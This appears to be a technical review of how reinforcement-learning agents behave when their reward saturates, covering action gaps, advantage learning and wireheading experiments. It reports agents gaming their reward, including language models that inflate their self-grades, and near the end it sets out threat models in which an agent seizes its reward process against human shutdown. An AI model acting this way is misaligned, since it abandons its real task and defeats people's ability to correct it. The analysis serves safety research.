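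Both papers recommend reward centering, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward. If a centered agent's reward register were stuck at 1, its estimated average would soon reach 1 and it would learn from a reward of 0, as in DRIFT. DRIFT may therefore predict the behavior of a centered agent better than that of an ordinary agent.

### When episodes can end

Constant rewards of 0 and 1 are no longer equivalent if an action can end the episode. Wan and colleagues note that adding the same constant to every reward changes the problem in such tasks. In a small test environment from *DERAIL* (2020), for example, every reward is +1, and the agent can either alternate between two states or move to a third that ends the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) uses "survival bias" for the preference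 for long episodes that positive rewards create, and "termination bias" for the preference for short ones that negative rewards create.

Suppose 1D-TOY gave a reward of 1 on every step, including the last, and had no time limit. The actor that drifted right would now have an optimal policy, worth 100, and the actor that drifted left would fail, ending each episode at once with a return of 1. For the actor that drifted left, a step left from the starting state is worth 1, and almost any step right is worth 1.99, because the actor ends the episode one step later. An exact critic would be flat on both sides of this jump, so nothing would move the actor away from −0.1. The agent could keep ending episodes immediately and lose 99% of the available return. A network that smooths the jump might get the actor unstuck, as in the original task, but nobody has reported running this version.

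### Actors stuck at their limits in larger tasks

Bjorck and colleagues found similar behavior in DrQv2, a DDPG-type agent that learns to control simulated bodies from camera images. In the walker task, its actions had an average size close to 1 early in every run, and the actor's gradients were tiny. In most runs, the agent escaped this state and then improved steadily. In the runs that failed, the actions stayed near their limits throughout training.

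Bjorck and colleagues attribute the failures to large raw outputs, which push tanh into its flat regions. The agent received nonzero rewards from the start, so a lack of reward was not the cause. Penalizing the square of the raw outputs raised the average score from 769 to 956 and cut the standard deviation between runs from 350 to 15. An actor can therefore get stuck even when the critic has a useful slope, but it can usually recover. With a constant reward, the critic has no lasting slope to help the actor recover.

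They also tried delaying all training until the agent received its first nonzero reward, which would prevent DRIFT-type drift. The delay did not help significantly, but they added it to an agent whose other changes already kept its actions away from the limits, so the result is only weak evidence that early drift is harmless.

Later work shows that saturation can be common. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) reports that in a trained agent of the SAC type, described below, 46.4% of raw action samples fell where the slope of tanh was below 0.05, which corresponds to actions beyond about 97.5% of the limit. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025), a study of aircraft control, attributes saturation to large learning rates and unsmooth policies. Its saturated controller kept acting aggressively and made tracking worse. The paper calls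 saturation irreversible, but the walker runs that recovered suggest that this is not always true.

Actors can also get stuck in the middle of the range. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2024) shows an actor trained with TD3, a successor to DDPG, at a local peak of its final critic while a better action existed elsewhere. The tasks in that paper had real peaks in value. If the reward were constant, the critic's only peaks would come from approximation error, but an actor that follows the critic's slope would still stop at them.

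### Designs that do not stay at a limit

Soft actor-critic (SAC) outputs a probability distribution over actions and earns a bonus for keeping it broad. Matheron and colleagues report that it solved 1D-TOY in all runs. *AFU* (2024) explains that where the critic is nearly flat, the bonus widens the distribution until the agent finds a slope. With a constant reward there is no slope to find, so the actions should spread out instead of settling at +0.1.

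How far the actions spread depends on the settings. SAC usually adjusts the weight of the bonus to reach a target level of randomness, and lowers the weight when the actions are more random than the target. A common target for one action dimension is the randomness of a uniform distribution of width 0.37, out of a full range of 2. The bonus spreads the actions out if they become less random than this, but while they are more random, the critic's errors can again concentrate them in one part of the range.

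SAC can get stuck too. *AFU* tests it on a one-step task whose reward peaks at 5 for an action of 0.1, falls to −44 at −0.6, and is 0 for all actions below that. The critic learned this reward function very precisely, but SAC's actions settled in the flat region below −0.6, separated from the peak by the steep dip in reward.

Matheron and colleagues also tried DDPG-argmax, which samples 100 actions and trains the actor to output the one with the highest estimated value. This reached 100% success on 1D-TOY. With a constant reward, the highest estimate would be the one with the largest upward error. The action with that estimate would keep changing, so the actor would behave more like an agent that keeps switching between discrete actions.

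### A frozen policy can push at full force

An actor stuck at +0.1 in DRIFT keeps acting even though it has stopped learning. On an open line, it would move right at top speed. If it met a wall, it would keep pushing against it, like the table-based agent that always takes the first action on its list. Exploration noise would still vary its steps, because DDPG adds the noise to the actor's output.

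Shamass describes a simulated cart that has to reach a target and stop. The fastest solution is full thrust one way and then full thrust the other. Ordinary SAC came close to the best possible score. A modified version that amplified pushes toward the limits used at least 90% of full thrust on 99% of steps, but reached the target in only 2% of trials. The modified training rule caused this, not a flat critic, but the result shows that an agent can use nearly full thrust almost all the time and still rarely complete its task.

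Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) found in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* that agents with working rewards often prefer the extremes of their range, so full force alone is not a sign of saturation. They also found that agents restricted to those extremes perform about as well on several standard tasks. The restricted agents cannot idle, whatever their reward. In the paper's analysis, the optimal action is "undetermined" when actions carry no penalty and have no effect on later reward. If force instead carries a penalty that the agent still receives, zero force becomes optimal.

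A penalty in the training rule can have a similar effect without being part of the reward. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent with a small penalty on the actor's raw outputs, like the one that fixed the walker. If the critic gave every action exactly the same value, this penalty would be the only remaining influence on the actor, and it would slowly return the action to 0, which for a motor means no force.

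With the penalty weight of 0.000001 that Bjorck and colleagues used, a critic slope of about 0.0006 would hold a raw output of 3, which produces 99.5% of full force. Holding a raw output of 5 would take a slope of about 0.055, because tanh is much flatter there. Whether the agent ends up idle or pushing against a wall could therefore depend on the penalty weight, which its designers chose for a different reason.

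## Experiments that change the size of the gap

A greedy agent switches between two actions when an update shifts the difference between their estimates by more than the learned gap. With a wider gap, updates of the same size would reverse fewer choices. Several groups have tried widening the gap on tasks with working rewards. None tested a stuck reward, but their update rules are simple enough to calculate what would happen when the true gap is zero.

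### Gap sizes in trained agents

Learned gaps in ordinary agents can be very small. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Double DQN on the Atari game Seaquest and found an average gap of about 0.04 across the states the agent visited, whose average value was about 15. Two actions separated by that gap switch order if the higher estimate falls and the lower one rises by just over 0.02 each, or about 0.13% of the average value. Wang and colleagues warn that a little noise in the updates can therefore make the policy switch abruptly. Some of the learned gap may itself be approximation error between equally good actions.

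Their remedy is the dueling network, which estimates the value of a state separately from the differences between actions:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A(s, a′) over all actions a′

Every update to a dueling network adjusts V, whichever action the agent took. Wang and colleagues tested the design on a corridor task with five actions, then added five or fifteen more that did nothing. Dueling and ordinary networks learned the correct values about equally fast with five actions, but the dueling network did better with ten or twenty. The added actions have exactly the same value as each other, so a dueling network might also learn a common value of 100 quickly when the register is stuck.

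Wang and colleagues also say the design is robust to noise that reorders actions, but the evidence for this is weaker. The R2D2 agent that Schaul and colleagues studied had a dueling network, and its greedy action still changed in about 6% of states with each update.

Nagarajan and colleagues share value between actions without adding any parameters. Their mean-expansion layer takes the network's raw outputs z and adds a multiple of their average to each:

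Q(s, a) = z(s, a) + k · average of z(s, a′) over all actions a′

k is usually the number of actions. With two actions, raw outputs of 3 and 1 become Q-values of 7 and 5. The difference is still 2, but the network can represent large Q-values with small outputs. If four actions are worth 100 each, each raw output only has to reach 20.

Nagarajan and colleagues added this layer to DQN and trained it on 57 Atari games. Overestimation fell in every game, and the relative gap, which is the action gap divided by the size of the average Q-value, rose in a large majority. Part of that rise may come from the smaller denominator, because the layer also made Q-values much smaller. If the Q-values halved while the action gap stayed at 0.04, the relative gap would double, but an error of the same size could still reverse the order of the actions. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that the network can devote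 more of its capacity to differences between actions when it no longer has to fit a large common value, but they say that a mechanistic explanation is still missing.

At a true tie, the layer can narrow the learned gap. In the earlier two-action example, a greedy agent started with both estimates at 0 and kept taking left, whose estimate rose to 10 while the estimate for right stayed at 0. With the layer and k = 2, every update that raises the estimate for left by 5 units also raises the estimate for right by 4. The agent still never tries right, but the estimate for right climbs toward 8, so the gap approaches 2 instead of 10. With 18 actions and k = 18, the gap would approach about 0.48.

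### The consistent Bellman operator

Bellemare and colleagues set out to widen the gaps. Q* reflects only the loss from a single deviation, so it understates the loss to an agent that wrongly ranks an action highest and takes it every time it returns to the same state.

Their cake example shows the difference. They give the bad state, to which eating leads half the time, a value of −2(1 + ε)/γ, where ε is a small positive number. Abstaining forever is worth 0, so eating once for a reward of 1 and then abstaining is worth

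1 + γ · [½ · 0 + ½ · (−2(1 + ε)/γ)] = −ε

The action gap is therefore ε. An agent that always eats has a lower value, v, because it faces the same choice again whenever it avoids the bad state:

v = −ε + (γ/2) · v, so v = −ε / (1 − γ/2)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bad state is worth about −2.04. Eating once lowers the return by 0.01, and always eating lowers it by about 0.0198.

The consistent Bellman operator, a rule that turns one set of estimates into the next, includes the larger loss of value in the Q-value. It differs from the ordinary operator only when an action leaves the state unchanged. Its target then uses the value of repeating that action instead of the value of the best action. In the cake example, this roughly doubles the gap, from 0.01 to 0.0198, and the value of abstaining remains 0.

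In other tasks the increase is much larger. Suppose the button task has only one state, so releasing the button leads back to that state. Under the ordinary rule, holding is worth 100 and releasing is worth 99. Under the consistent rule, the value of releasing equals 0 + 0.99 times itself, which makes it 0. Holding is still worth 100, so the gap grows from 1 to 100. With the stuck register, the value of each action equals 1 + 0.99 times itself, so both actions are worth 100 and the gap is still zero.

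The consistent rule does, however, slow the closing of an arbitrary gap when the underrated action is idling. Suppose the register is stuck, the highest estimate is 100, and an idle action that leaves the state unchanged has an estimate of 100 − d. An ordinary full update would raise that estimate to 100. The consistent rule raises it to 1 + 0.99 · (100 − d) = 100 − 0.99d, which closes only 1% of the gap, so halving the gap takes 69 updates. An underrated action that leads to a different state worth 100 would still recover in one update. An agent that underrated idling when its reward got stuck could therefore avoid idling for longer than other underrated actions.

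### Advantage learning

Few large tasks return an agent to exactly the same state, so Bellemare and colleagues also studied a rule that does not require this. Advantage learning, which Baird proposed in 1999, lowers each estimate in proportion to how far it is behind the highest one:

new Q(s, a) = T(s, a) − α · [max over a′ of Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

T(s, a) is the ordinary Q-learning target, averaged over possible next states. The penalty strength is α, where 0 ≤ α < 1; it is not the step size. The greedy action has no shortfall, so it keeps its ordinary target. If another action has a shortfall of 2 and α = 0.9, the rule sets its estimate 1.8 below its ordinary target.

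The consistent operator is a special case in which α equals γ times the probability that the action leaves the state unchanged.

Persistent advantage learning encourages the agent to repeat actions. It compares the result of the formula above with the value of taking the same action again in the next state, and keeps the larger:

new Q(s, a) = the larger of [advantage-learning value] and [average of r + γ · Q(s′, a)]

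The penalty on an action disappears if the action is certain to be greedy in the next state too. When the register is stuck, only errors determine which action is greedy in that state, so this rule could produce long runs of one action that reward does not explain.

Bellemare and colleagues prove that both rules preserve optimal behavior when the agent can represent its estimates exactly. Their proof covers any rule that never sets an estimate above its ordinary target, or below that target by more than α times the action's current shortfall. Suboptimal actions stay suboptimal, and their final shortfalls are at least as large as under the ordinary rule.

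### Results on a bicycle and on Atari

Bellemare and colleagues first tested the consistent operator on a simulated bicycle. The agent had to keep its balance and ride to a goal one kilometer away, making a decision every hundredth of a second. A successful ride usually took at least 50,000 steps, so each decision contributed very little.

In the bicycle experiment, the learner stored values only at the points of a coarse grid, with ten points for each of six variables, and interpolated between them. One grid cell covered 36 degrees of direction relative to the goal, but a single step typically changed that direction by less than 0.18 degrees, so most decisions depended on interpolated values. Under the ordinary rule, early policies made the bicycle circle the goal forever. Under the consistent rule, the bicycle stayed upright and reached the goal after fewer rounds of computation. On a grid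 with eight points per variable, only the consistent rule produced a policy that reached the goal.

Exploration cannot explain the difference, because both rules updated every grid point in every round. Both rules also give the best action at each grid point the same value. They differ in how far they lower the values of the other actions, which matters when the agent interpolates between points.

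For the Atari tests, Bellemare and colleagues changed only DQN's update rule. They trained on 60 games for 100 million frames, with ten runs per game. To make the games less predictable, the environment repeated the agent's previous action instead of using the new one on 25% of frames. Advantage learning scored significantly higher than DQN on 37 games, and persistent advantage learning did so on 35. Each scored significantly lower than DQN on one game.

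In separate runs of 200 million frames without the rejected actions, the median improvement over DQN was 8.4% for advantage learning and 9.1% for the persistent version. The mean improvements were 27.0% and 32.5%, so a minority of games account for much of the gain. Asterix is an extreme case, with best scores of 6,075 for DQN, 12,852 for advantage learning and 19,565 for the persistent version. It was also one of the five games on which Bellemare and colleagues tuned α.

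Bellemare and colleagues then compared the learned Q-values along one recorded game of Space Invaders. Both new rules gave much larger gaps than DQN, along with lower and more realistic values. The higher scores could therefore come from less overestimation as well as from wider gaps. The researchers think the two are connected, because overestimation is greatest when several estimates are close together.

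*Unifying Value Iteration, Advantage Learning, and Dynamic Policy Programming* (Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) reports a less encouraging result on overestimation. In its toy task, the agent had 100 actions in each state. In the starting state, half of them led toward a random reward that averaged −0.1, and the other half led away from it. Over 1,000 runs, overestimation harmed both the ordinary rule and advantage learning, so a wider gap evidently does not remove the bias in every task.

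### Advantage learning at a true tie

Suppose two actions tie, so their ordinary targets both equal T, but the first action's current estimate is higher by d. After one full update with advantage learning, the first action's estimate is T and the second's is T − αd, so the gap is αd. Each further update multiplies the gap by α again, so it shrinks toward zero. With α = 0.9, a gap of 10 takes 66 updates to fall below 0.01, while the ordinary rule would close it in one.

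Now suppose that approximation error favors the first action by the same amount e at every update. The gap then follows

new d = αd + e

and settles where d = αd + e, which gives d = e/(1 − α). For α = 0.9, this is ten times e. An error of 0.01 produces a lasting gap of 0.1.

Kozuno and colleagues prove the corresponding result for exact updates. The highest estimate converges to the true value V*, and every other estimate converges to V* + (Q* − V*)/(1 − α). Advantage learning with α = 0.9 therefore multiplies every true gap by ten, which leaves a gap of zero unchanged. It cannot create a real preference between tied actions, but it can make an arbitrary preference larger and longer-lasting.

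Advantage learning increases a true gap and a constant error by the same factor, so it does not correct a constant error larger than the gap. For example, the action with an extra one-in-a-thousand risk of permanent loss is 0.099 worse than the safe action. If errors consistently favor the risky action by 0.2, an ordinary agent prefers it by 0.101. An agent with advantage learning prefers it by 1.01, and its wrong choice would be harder to change.

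The method helps when errors fluctuate, because they partly cancel as they accumulate. If every update adds a fresh, independent error with standard deviation σ to the difference between two estimates, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of

σ / √(1 − α²)

For α = 0.9, the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of about 2.3σ, while the true gap is ten times larger than an ordinary agent's. In the earlier illustration with σ = 0.141, advantage learning would reduce how often the agent prefers the risky action from 24% to about 0.1%.

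| What separates two actions | Learned gap under the ordinary rule | Learned gap with α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A leftover gap of 1, ten updates later | 0 | 0.35 |
| A constant error of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| A true gap of 0.099, without errors | 0.099 | 0.99 |
| Fresh errors with a standard deviation of 0.141 | Typically 0.141, in either direction | Typically 0.32, in either direction |

Errors in a real network probably have both a lasting and a fluctuating part. Kozuno and colleagues mention that lasting errors can come from the limits of what a network can represent and from data that cover only the states and actions the current policy favors. They also show that errors fade more slowly as α approaches 1.

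At α = 1, differences between tied actions never fade. According to Kozuno and colleagues' formula, if two actions are each worth 100 and their estimates start at 3 and 1, the estimates approach 100 and 98 and stay there. The agent would keep any preference in its starting estimates, even with perfect updates.

Bellemare and colleagues describe another rule with this property, a "lazy" operator that changes an estimate only if the change would affect the greedy action. In its most extreme version, if the register is stuck and the estimates are 100 and 50, the second stays at 50 forever, because raising it to its target of 100 would only create a tie. They point out that such a rule may therefore value only one of several optimal actions correctly.

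Advantage learning could also prolong habits from before the reward got stuck. If one action had a true advantage of 1 on the original task, an agent with α = 0.9 would have learned a gap of 10. After the register sticks, the gap would take 44 full updates to fall below 0.1. Bellemare and colleagues computed the penalty from the older copy of the network, refreshed every 10,000 decisions. Even if the network fitted every target perfectly, 44 refreshes would take about eight hours of play at 15 decisions per second.

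### The effect on churn

Schaul and colleagues used advantage learning to test whether small gaps contribute to policy churn. On five Atari games, the learned gaps grew steadily during training, and the greedy action changed in substantially fewer states per update than with ordinary double Q-learning. Larger gaps also tended to go with less churn across runs and training stages of the same algorithm.

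The tie calculation suggests that churn would fall even if every action had the same value. Suppose two actions tie and the difference between their estimates receives a fresh Gaussian error in each round. Under the ordinary rule, each round's ranking is independent of the last, so the greedy action changes in 50% of rounds. Under advantage learning, a share α of the old difference carries over, and the probability of a change is

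arccos(α) / π

The churn rate is about 14% for α = 0.9 and 4.5% for α = 0.99. Over a long period, each action would still be greedy half the time, but in longer stretches. Real churn rates would differ because network errors are neither independent nor Gaussian.

An agent trained with advantage learning could behave quite consistently while its reward register is stuck at its maximum, even though no action has an advantage. An observer who measured a large learned gap between action values and little churn in the agent's preferred action would have to know the update rule before treating either as evidence that the agent's choice affected its reward.

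The Atari agents still explored usefully when the gaps were wider. When Schaul and colleagues removed random actions by setting ε to 0, the agent with advantage learning had less churn than the one with ordinary double Q-learning, but it still trained successfully and performed better.

### Small gaps or uneven gaps?

In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) directly tested whether small gaps are themselves the problem and found little support for the idea, though these results might suggest it.

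Van Seijen and colleagues used an agent that moved left or right along a chain of 50 states, with a reward at each end. Moves sometimes went the wrong way, and going left was always the best choice. The agent estimated Q-values as a linear function of features, each covering one to five neighboring states. These features could represent the correct values exactly. The researchers updated the estimates for every state and action in each round, which removed any effect of exploration, and counted a policy as successful only if it went left in all 50 states.

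With one feature per state, which amounts to a table, the agent succeeded at every discount factor γ. With wider features, performance dropped sharply once γ fell below a threshold that rose with feature width. A lower γ makes gaps smaller far from the reward, so small gaps seemed a natural explanation for the drop.

Van Seijen and colleagues then ran two variations:

- They multiplied all rewards by 100, which made every gap 100 times larger. If small gaps caused the failures, the agent should have succeeded at lower discount factors.
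- They added rewards that raised every Q-value by exactly 100 and left the gaps unchanged. If gaps that are small relative to the Q-values caused the failures, performance should have become worse.

Neither change made a significant difference. The first result is unsurprising for a linear learner, because if its estimates start at zero, multiplying the rewards by 100 multiplies every estimate and error by 100. The second change is more informative because it creates the combination of high values and small gaps that a saturated agent faces.

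Van Seijen and colleagues blame uneven gaps instead. In a simplified chain with no random moves and a reward of 1 only at the left end, a state k steps from the reward has a gap of γ^(k−1) · (1 − γ²), except at the far end. Between k = 1 and k = 49, the gap shrinks by a factor of about 1.6 when γ = 0.99, about 157 when γ = 0.9, and about 280 trillion when γ = 0.5. They measure this unevenness as the standard deviation of the logarithm of the gap across states with a nonzero gap. They tentatively suggest that training on squared error leads to errors of similar size everywhere, although states with tiny gaps need much smaller errors.

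To make gaps more even, they train the agent on a logarithm of the Q-value:

f(Q) = c · ln(Q + γ^k) + d

The constant k sets roughly how many steps away a reward of 1 can be before the differences become too small to represent, while c and d only rescale and shift the result. In the simplified chain, going left is worth 1/γ² times as much as going right in nearly every state, so the difference between their logarithms is almost constant until the cutoff. The full method uses separate estimates for positive and negative rewards, and a second step size to limit the bias from averaging logarithms of random outcomes.

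With this mapping, the agent performed well on the chain at all the discount factors Van Seijen and colleagues tested, including those at which ordinary Q-learning had failed. This supports the idea that uneven gaps caused the failures, though a logarithm changes more than how even the gaps are. A deep version, LogDQN, also performed strongly on 55 Atari games with γ = 0.96, lower than the 0.99 that worked best for DQN. Setting γ to 0.5 or 0.1 brought no further improvement on the six games used for tuning. Van Seijen and colleagues suspect that other effects contributed to LogDQN's success.

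### High values and small gaps under saturation

The chain results suggest that an agent can still rank actions correctly when values are near 100. With the button, an agent could learn a common value of 100 and still distinguish holding from releasing. When the register is stuck, no state has a positive gap, so there is no correct ranking to learn and the measure of unevenness does not apply.

Under conditional saturation, gaps can differ greatly in size even when γ is 0.99. Releasing a button that locks for good produces a gap of 100, while a one-in-a-million risk of permanent loss produces a gap of about 0.0001. If van Seijen and colleagues are right, an agent that has to learn both may estimate values accurately enough for the first but far too inaccurately for the second. It would then protect its reward from obvious threats but respond almost arbitrarily to remote ones.

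Deep networks may cope less well with high values than the chain agent did, partly because of how they collect data. Van Seijen and colleagues updated all actions equally often, so the climb toward 100 favored none of them, whereas it does favor some actions when a greedy agent collects its own data. This may be why higher values hardly affected the chain agent but did affect the standard methods that Naik and colleagues tested.

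The chain agent was also linear throughout, and Schaul and colleagues found much less churn with linear functions than with deep networks. The chain experiments therefore largely exclude the interference between estimates that makes greedy choices unstable. Van Seijen and colleagues also note that rescaling values can by itself affect deep agents, because their optimizers are more complicated than the chain agent's. The result for rewards multiplied by 100 may therefore not carry over to deep agents either.

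The logarithmic mapping would not equalize gaps near the maximum value on its own. Losing one step of reward lowers the value from 100 to 99, while a permanent loss of reward that is certain to begin 1,000 steps ahead lowers it to about 99.9957. The first gap is about 230 times the second, and taking logarithms barely changes that ratio because a logarithm is almost a straight line over such a narrow range.

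A designer could instead subtract 1 from every reward, provided no action can end the run. Keeping the reward would then be worth 0, and the agent would learn the logarithm of the expected loss. With k = 1,000 and c = 1, the gap would be about 10 for the immediate loss and 4.6 for the remote one, which is nearly half as large. If a stuck register passed on a constant 1, every expected loss would be 0, and the mapping would have no difference to enlarge.

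## Studies of agents that control their own reward

No study appears to have measured learned action gaps in an agent whose reward was stuck at its maximum. A few experiments record what agents did once they could control their own reward, but in all of them some actions still changed that reward, so they are evidence about conditional saturation or about reward that never fully saturated.

### A gridworld with a corrupt tile

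The clearest case with a value-based learner is a 25-square gridworld that Everitt and colleagues built. On one corrupt tile, the agent observed a reward of 1, the maximum, although its designers intended a reward of 0 there. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a genuine reward of 0.9. Empty tiles gave 0.1, and walking into a wall gave 0. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and reaching the corrupt tile did not reset it.

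A Q-learning agent with ε = 0.1 spent almost all of a million steps on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles on the grid, it observed an average reward of 0.924, but the intended reward averaged 0.0092.

The agent received maximum reward only while it stayed on the corrupt tile. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 10, while stepping onto an empty tile and back is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1. The true gap between staying and stepping off is therefore 0.9, or 0.1 if the agent can step onto a goal tile instead. *CIRL Wireheading* (tom4everitt, 2017) describes wireheading the same way, as finding a corrupt state with high reward and preferring actions that keep the agent there.

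Everitt and colleagues did not report Q-values, but judging from their averages, the greedy action at the corrupt tile very probably stayed the same once the agent had settled. With five actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes a non-greedy action on 8% of steps. If it left the tile only on those steps and always headed straight back, its observed reward would average about 0.92, almost exactly the measured figure. The 100 runs also differed by less than 0.001.

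A softmax agent with β = 2 averaged between 0.66 and 0.67 on the same grids. If β multiplies the Q-values, a gap of 0.9 makes staying about six times as likely as each of the four moves, which gives an average of roughly 0.68. Dividing by β would give a much lower average. The close match between the predicted 0.68 and the observed average is a good sign that the learned gaps were close to the true ones, as one would expect on such a small grid.

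In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) also used Q-learning. They added a "drug" to the game Snake that gave 1.5 or 6 times the reward of an ordinary seed but made the snake grow by four or eight squares instead of one, making the rest of the game harder. The trained agents ate slightly more drugs than seeds and scored worse than agents whose drug gave no reward. But the agent had to reach another drug to get the drug's reward again, so its reward never stayed at a maximum.

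### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer a question and then grade their own answer between 0 and 1. The tasks were judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy.

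When Llama's own grade set its reward on summarization, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. A model that never graded itself and learned from the external measure had an accuracy of about 0.20. Llama's self-grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92, and ordinary overconfidence accounts for the rest. On sentiment, the inflation was only about 0.20.

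This setup contains both kinds of case. The model has to keep giving high grades to keep its reward, but for any given grade, all answers earn the same reward. The answers are therefore the closest these experiments come to showing behavior under unconditional saturation. Llama mostly abandoned the tasks, while Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right. Nothing in the reward favored correct arithmetic, so Mistral's accuracy was probably left over from earlier training.

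The evidence applies to action gaps only by analogy, because the models had no Q-values. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that makes an output more likely when its reward is above a running average and less likely when it is below. The update covers the answer and the grade together, so an answer that happens to come with a high grade also becomes more likely. If the grade is 1 every time, the running average approaches 1 and the updates shrink toward zero. With Africa and Ting's settings, the difference between reward and average would fall below 1% of its starting size after 44 of the 500 training rounds. The answers would then stay close to what they were at that point.

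### Agents that relieve their own needs

In the most recent experiment, by Metoyer, an agent can reset three artificial needs with one action. In a puzzle that requires finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal, the agent learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second puzzle, it learned the task in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

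The agents' choices stayed close to random, and they did not settle into pressing the reset button. The entropy of their choices (a measure of randomness) was between 1.84 and 1.94, while uniform choice among seven actions gives 1.95. Depending on the setting, they used the reset on 6% to 27% of steps. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%.

The agents' reward was not saturated. Their needs grew back over time, and relieving them could earn at most 0.75 per episode. The agents collected 93% to 96% of that, but also solving the puzzle would have brought the total to at least 1.46. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that a nearly random agent presses the reset often enough to collect most of the available relief. Such an agent would have little left to learn except when to press. That resembles a near-tie between actions, but the learner was PPO, which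 has no Q-values. Metoyer also did not test whether the strength of PPO's bonus for random choice affected the result.

A small penalty for using the reset changed the outcome. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs learned the task, and with 0.1 all 20 did. In a simplified version of the puzzle, using the reset perfectly was worth only 0.012 more than never using it, so even the lower penalty nearly cancelled its benefit. The agents evidently needed a much larger difference in value than an exact planner would.

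Metoyer also mentions a 2026 experiment by Osei in which a deep Q-network, which is at least a value-based learner, exploited a cheap sensor for nearly maximal reward and never achieved its real objective. The agent presumably has to keep exploiting the sensor to keep receiving the reward, so saturation would again depend on its actions.

### The claim that a wireheaded agent goes idle

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed in a tongue-in-cheek tweet, quoted in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". The forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading* goes further and suggests that such an AI would "brick" itself, ignoring commands and losing interest in everything else.

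Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, reports a weaker version, that a system able to produce its own reward would stop doing anything useful to people. This is easier to defend because an agent can be useless without being idle, for example if it pushes against a wall at full force forever.

Yampolskiy also quotes a real case of idleness. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, made discoveries by revising its own rules. Lenat sometimes ran it overnight and found in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Eurisko was not a value-based learner, but the case shows that idleness requires inaction to rate higher than action. Under Eurisko's new rules it did, because any action risked an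 error.

The Q-learning agent on the corrupt tile also stayed still after it found maximum reward, because staying was worth 0.9 more than stepping onto an empty tile. If the corrupt reward had moved around the grid, the agent would have had a reason to follow it, so its staying still is not clear support for the claim.

Maximal reward would make a value-based agent go idle only if the reward stayed maximal whatever the agent did. All actions would then be tied, and the agent would also have to break the tie in favor of inaction, for example because its tie-breaking rule listed inaction first.

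### The reply that it would protect its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent may conclude that its goal is to have the reward sent, since no observation could refute this. It would then have an incentive to take over the process that provides the reward. Cohen and Hutter describe what might follow in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. If a camera supplies the reward, the agent would have an incentive to use all available energy to fortify the camera, leaving none for people. They assume that the agent can gain that much power and would beat humans in a direct contest.

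A reader's comment on *The Lebowski Theorem* similarly argues that an AI that only hacks its reward will be turned off within days, whereas one that first builds another AI to protect it could keep its maximum reward until the sun burns out.

This reply assumes conditional saturation, because something must be able to interrupt the reward. The strength of the incentive depends on how much reward the agent gives up to protect itself and how heavily it discounts the future. Suppose the reward is 1 per step, γ is 0.99, and at each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people permanently cut off the reward. Without protection, the agent's expected discounted return is about 91. If the agent gives up five steps of reward to build a fortress that removes the risk, its return rises to about 94.6. If it must give up ten steps, its return falls to about 89.5, so it does better without the fortress.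 With γ = 0.999, the ten-step fortress nearly doubles the return, from about 500 to 980.

The agent must also have learned that protection is better. Exploration gave the Q-learning agent on the corrupt tile plenty of practice, making it take a non-greedy action about 80,000 times in a million steps. But an agent can lose reward permanently only once, and by then it is too late to use what it learns. An agent that learns values only from its own experience may therefore never learn to prevent such a loss, however much better protection truly is. An agent that predicts consequences with a model of the world could foresee the loss. The reply is much more convincing for that kind of agent, which is also the kind Cohen and colleagues have in mind.

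Developers could also benefit from a positive gap. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving a reward-seeking AI what it wants as long as nobody catches it behaving dangerously. The AI would then lose reward by misbehaving, but only to the extent that it expected to be caught.

### A test with constant maximal reward

The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. A deep Q-network could first learn an ordinary task on a 25-square grid with four moves and a "stay put" action. If the goal moved every 20 steps or so, there would be 625 combinations of agent and goal position, few enough to calculate Q* exactly. Staying put would sometimes be the best choice, so the agent wouldn't start out biased against it.

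The experimenter would then copy the trained agent and continue under different conditions:

| Copy | Reward after the switch | Learning | True action gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 1 after every action | On | 0 |
| Frozen | 1 after every action | Off | 0 |
| Matched | A constant that fits the agent's current values | On | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 on one tile, 0 elsewhere | On | Above 0 on that tile |
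| Control | Same as before | On | Same as before |

The matched copy would separate the effect of tied action values from the effect of the estimates' large rise toward 100. If the agent's values average 15 when the switch happens, a constant reward of 0.15 with γ = 0.99 makes every action worth exactly 15. All actions tie, as they do with a reward of 1, but the estimates need to change much less.

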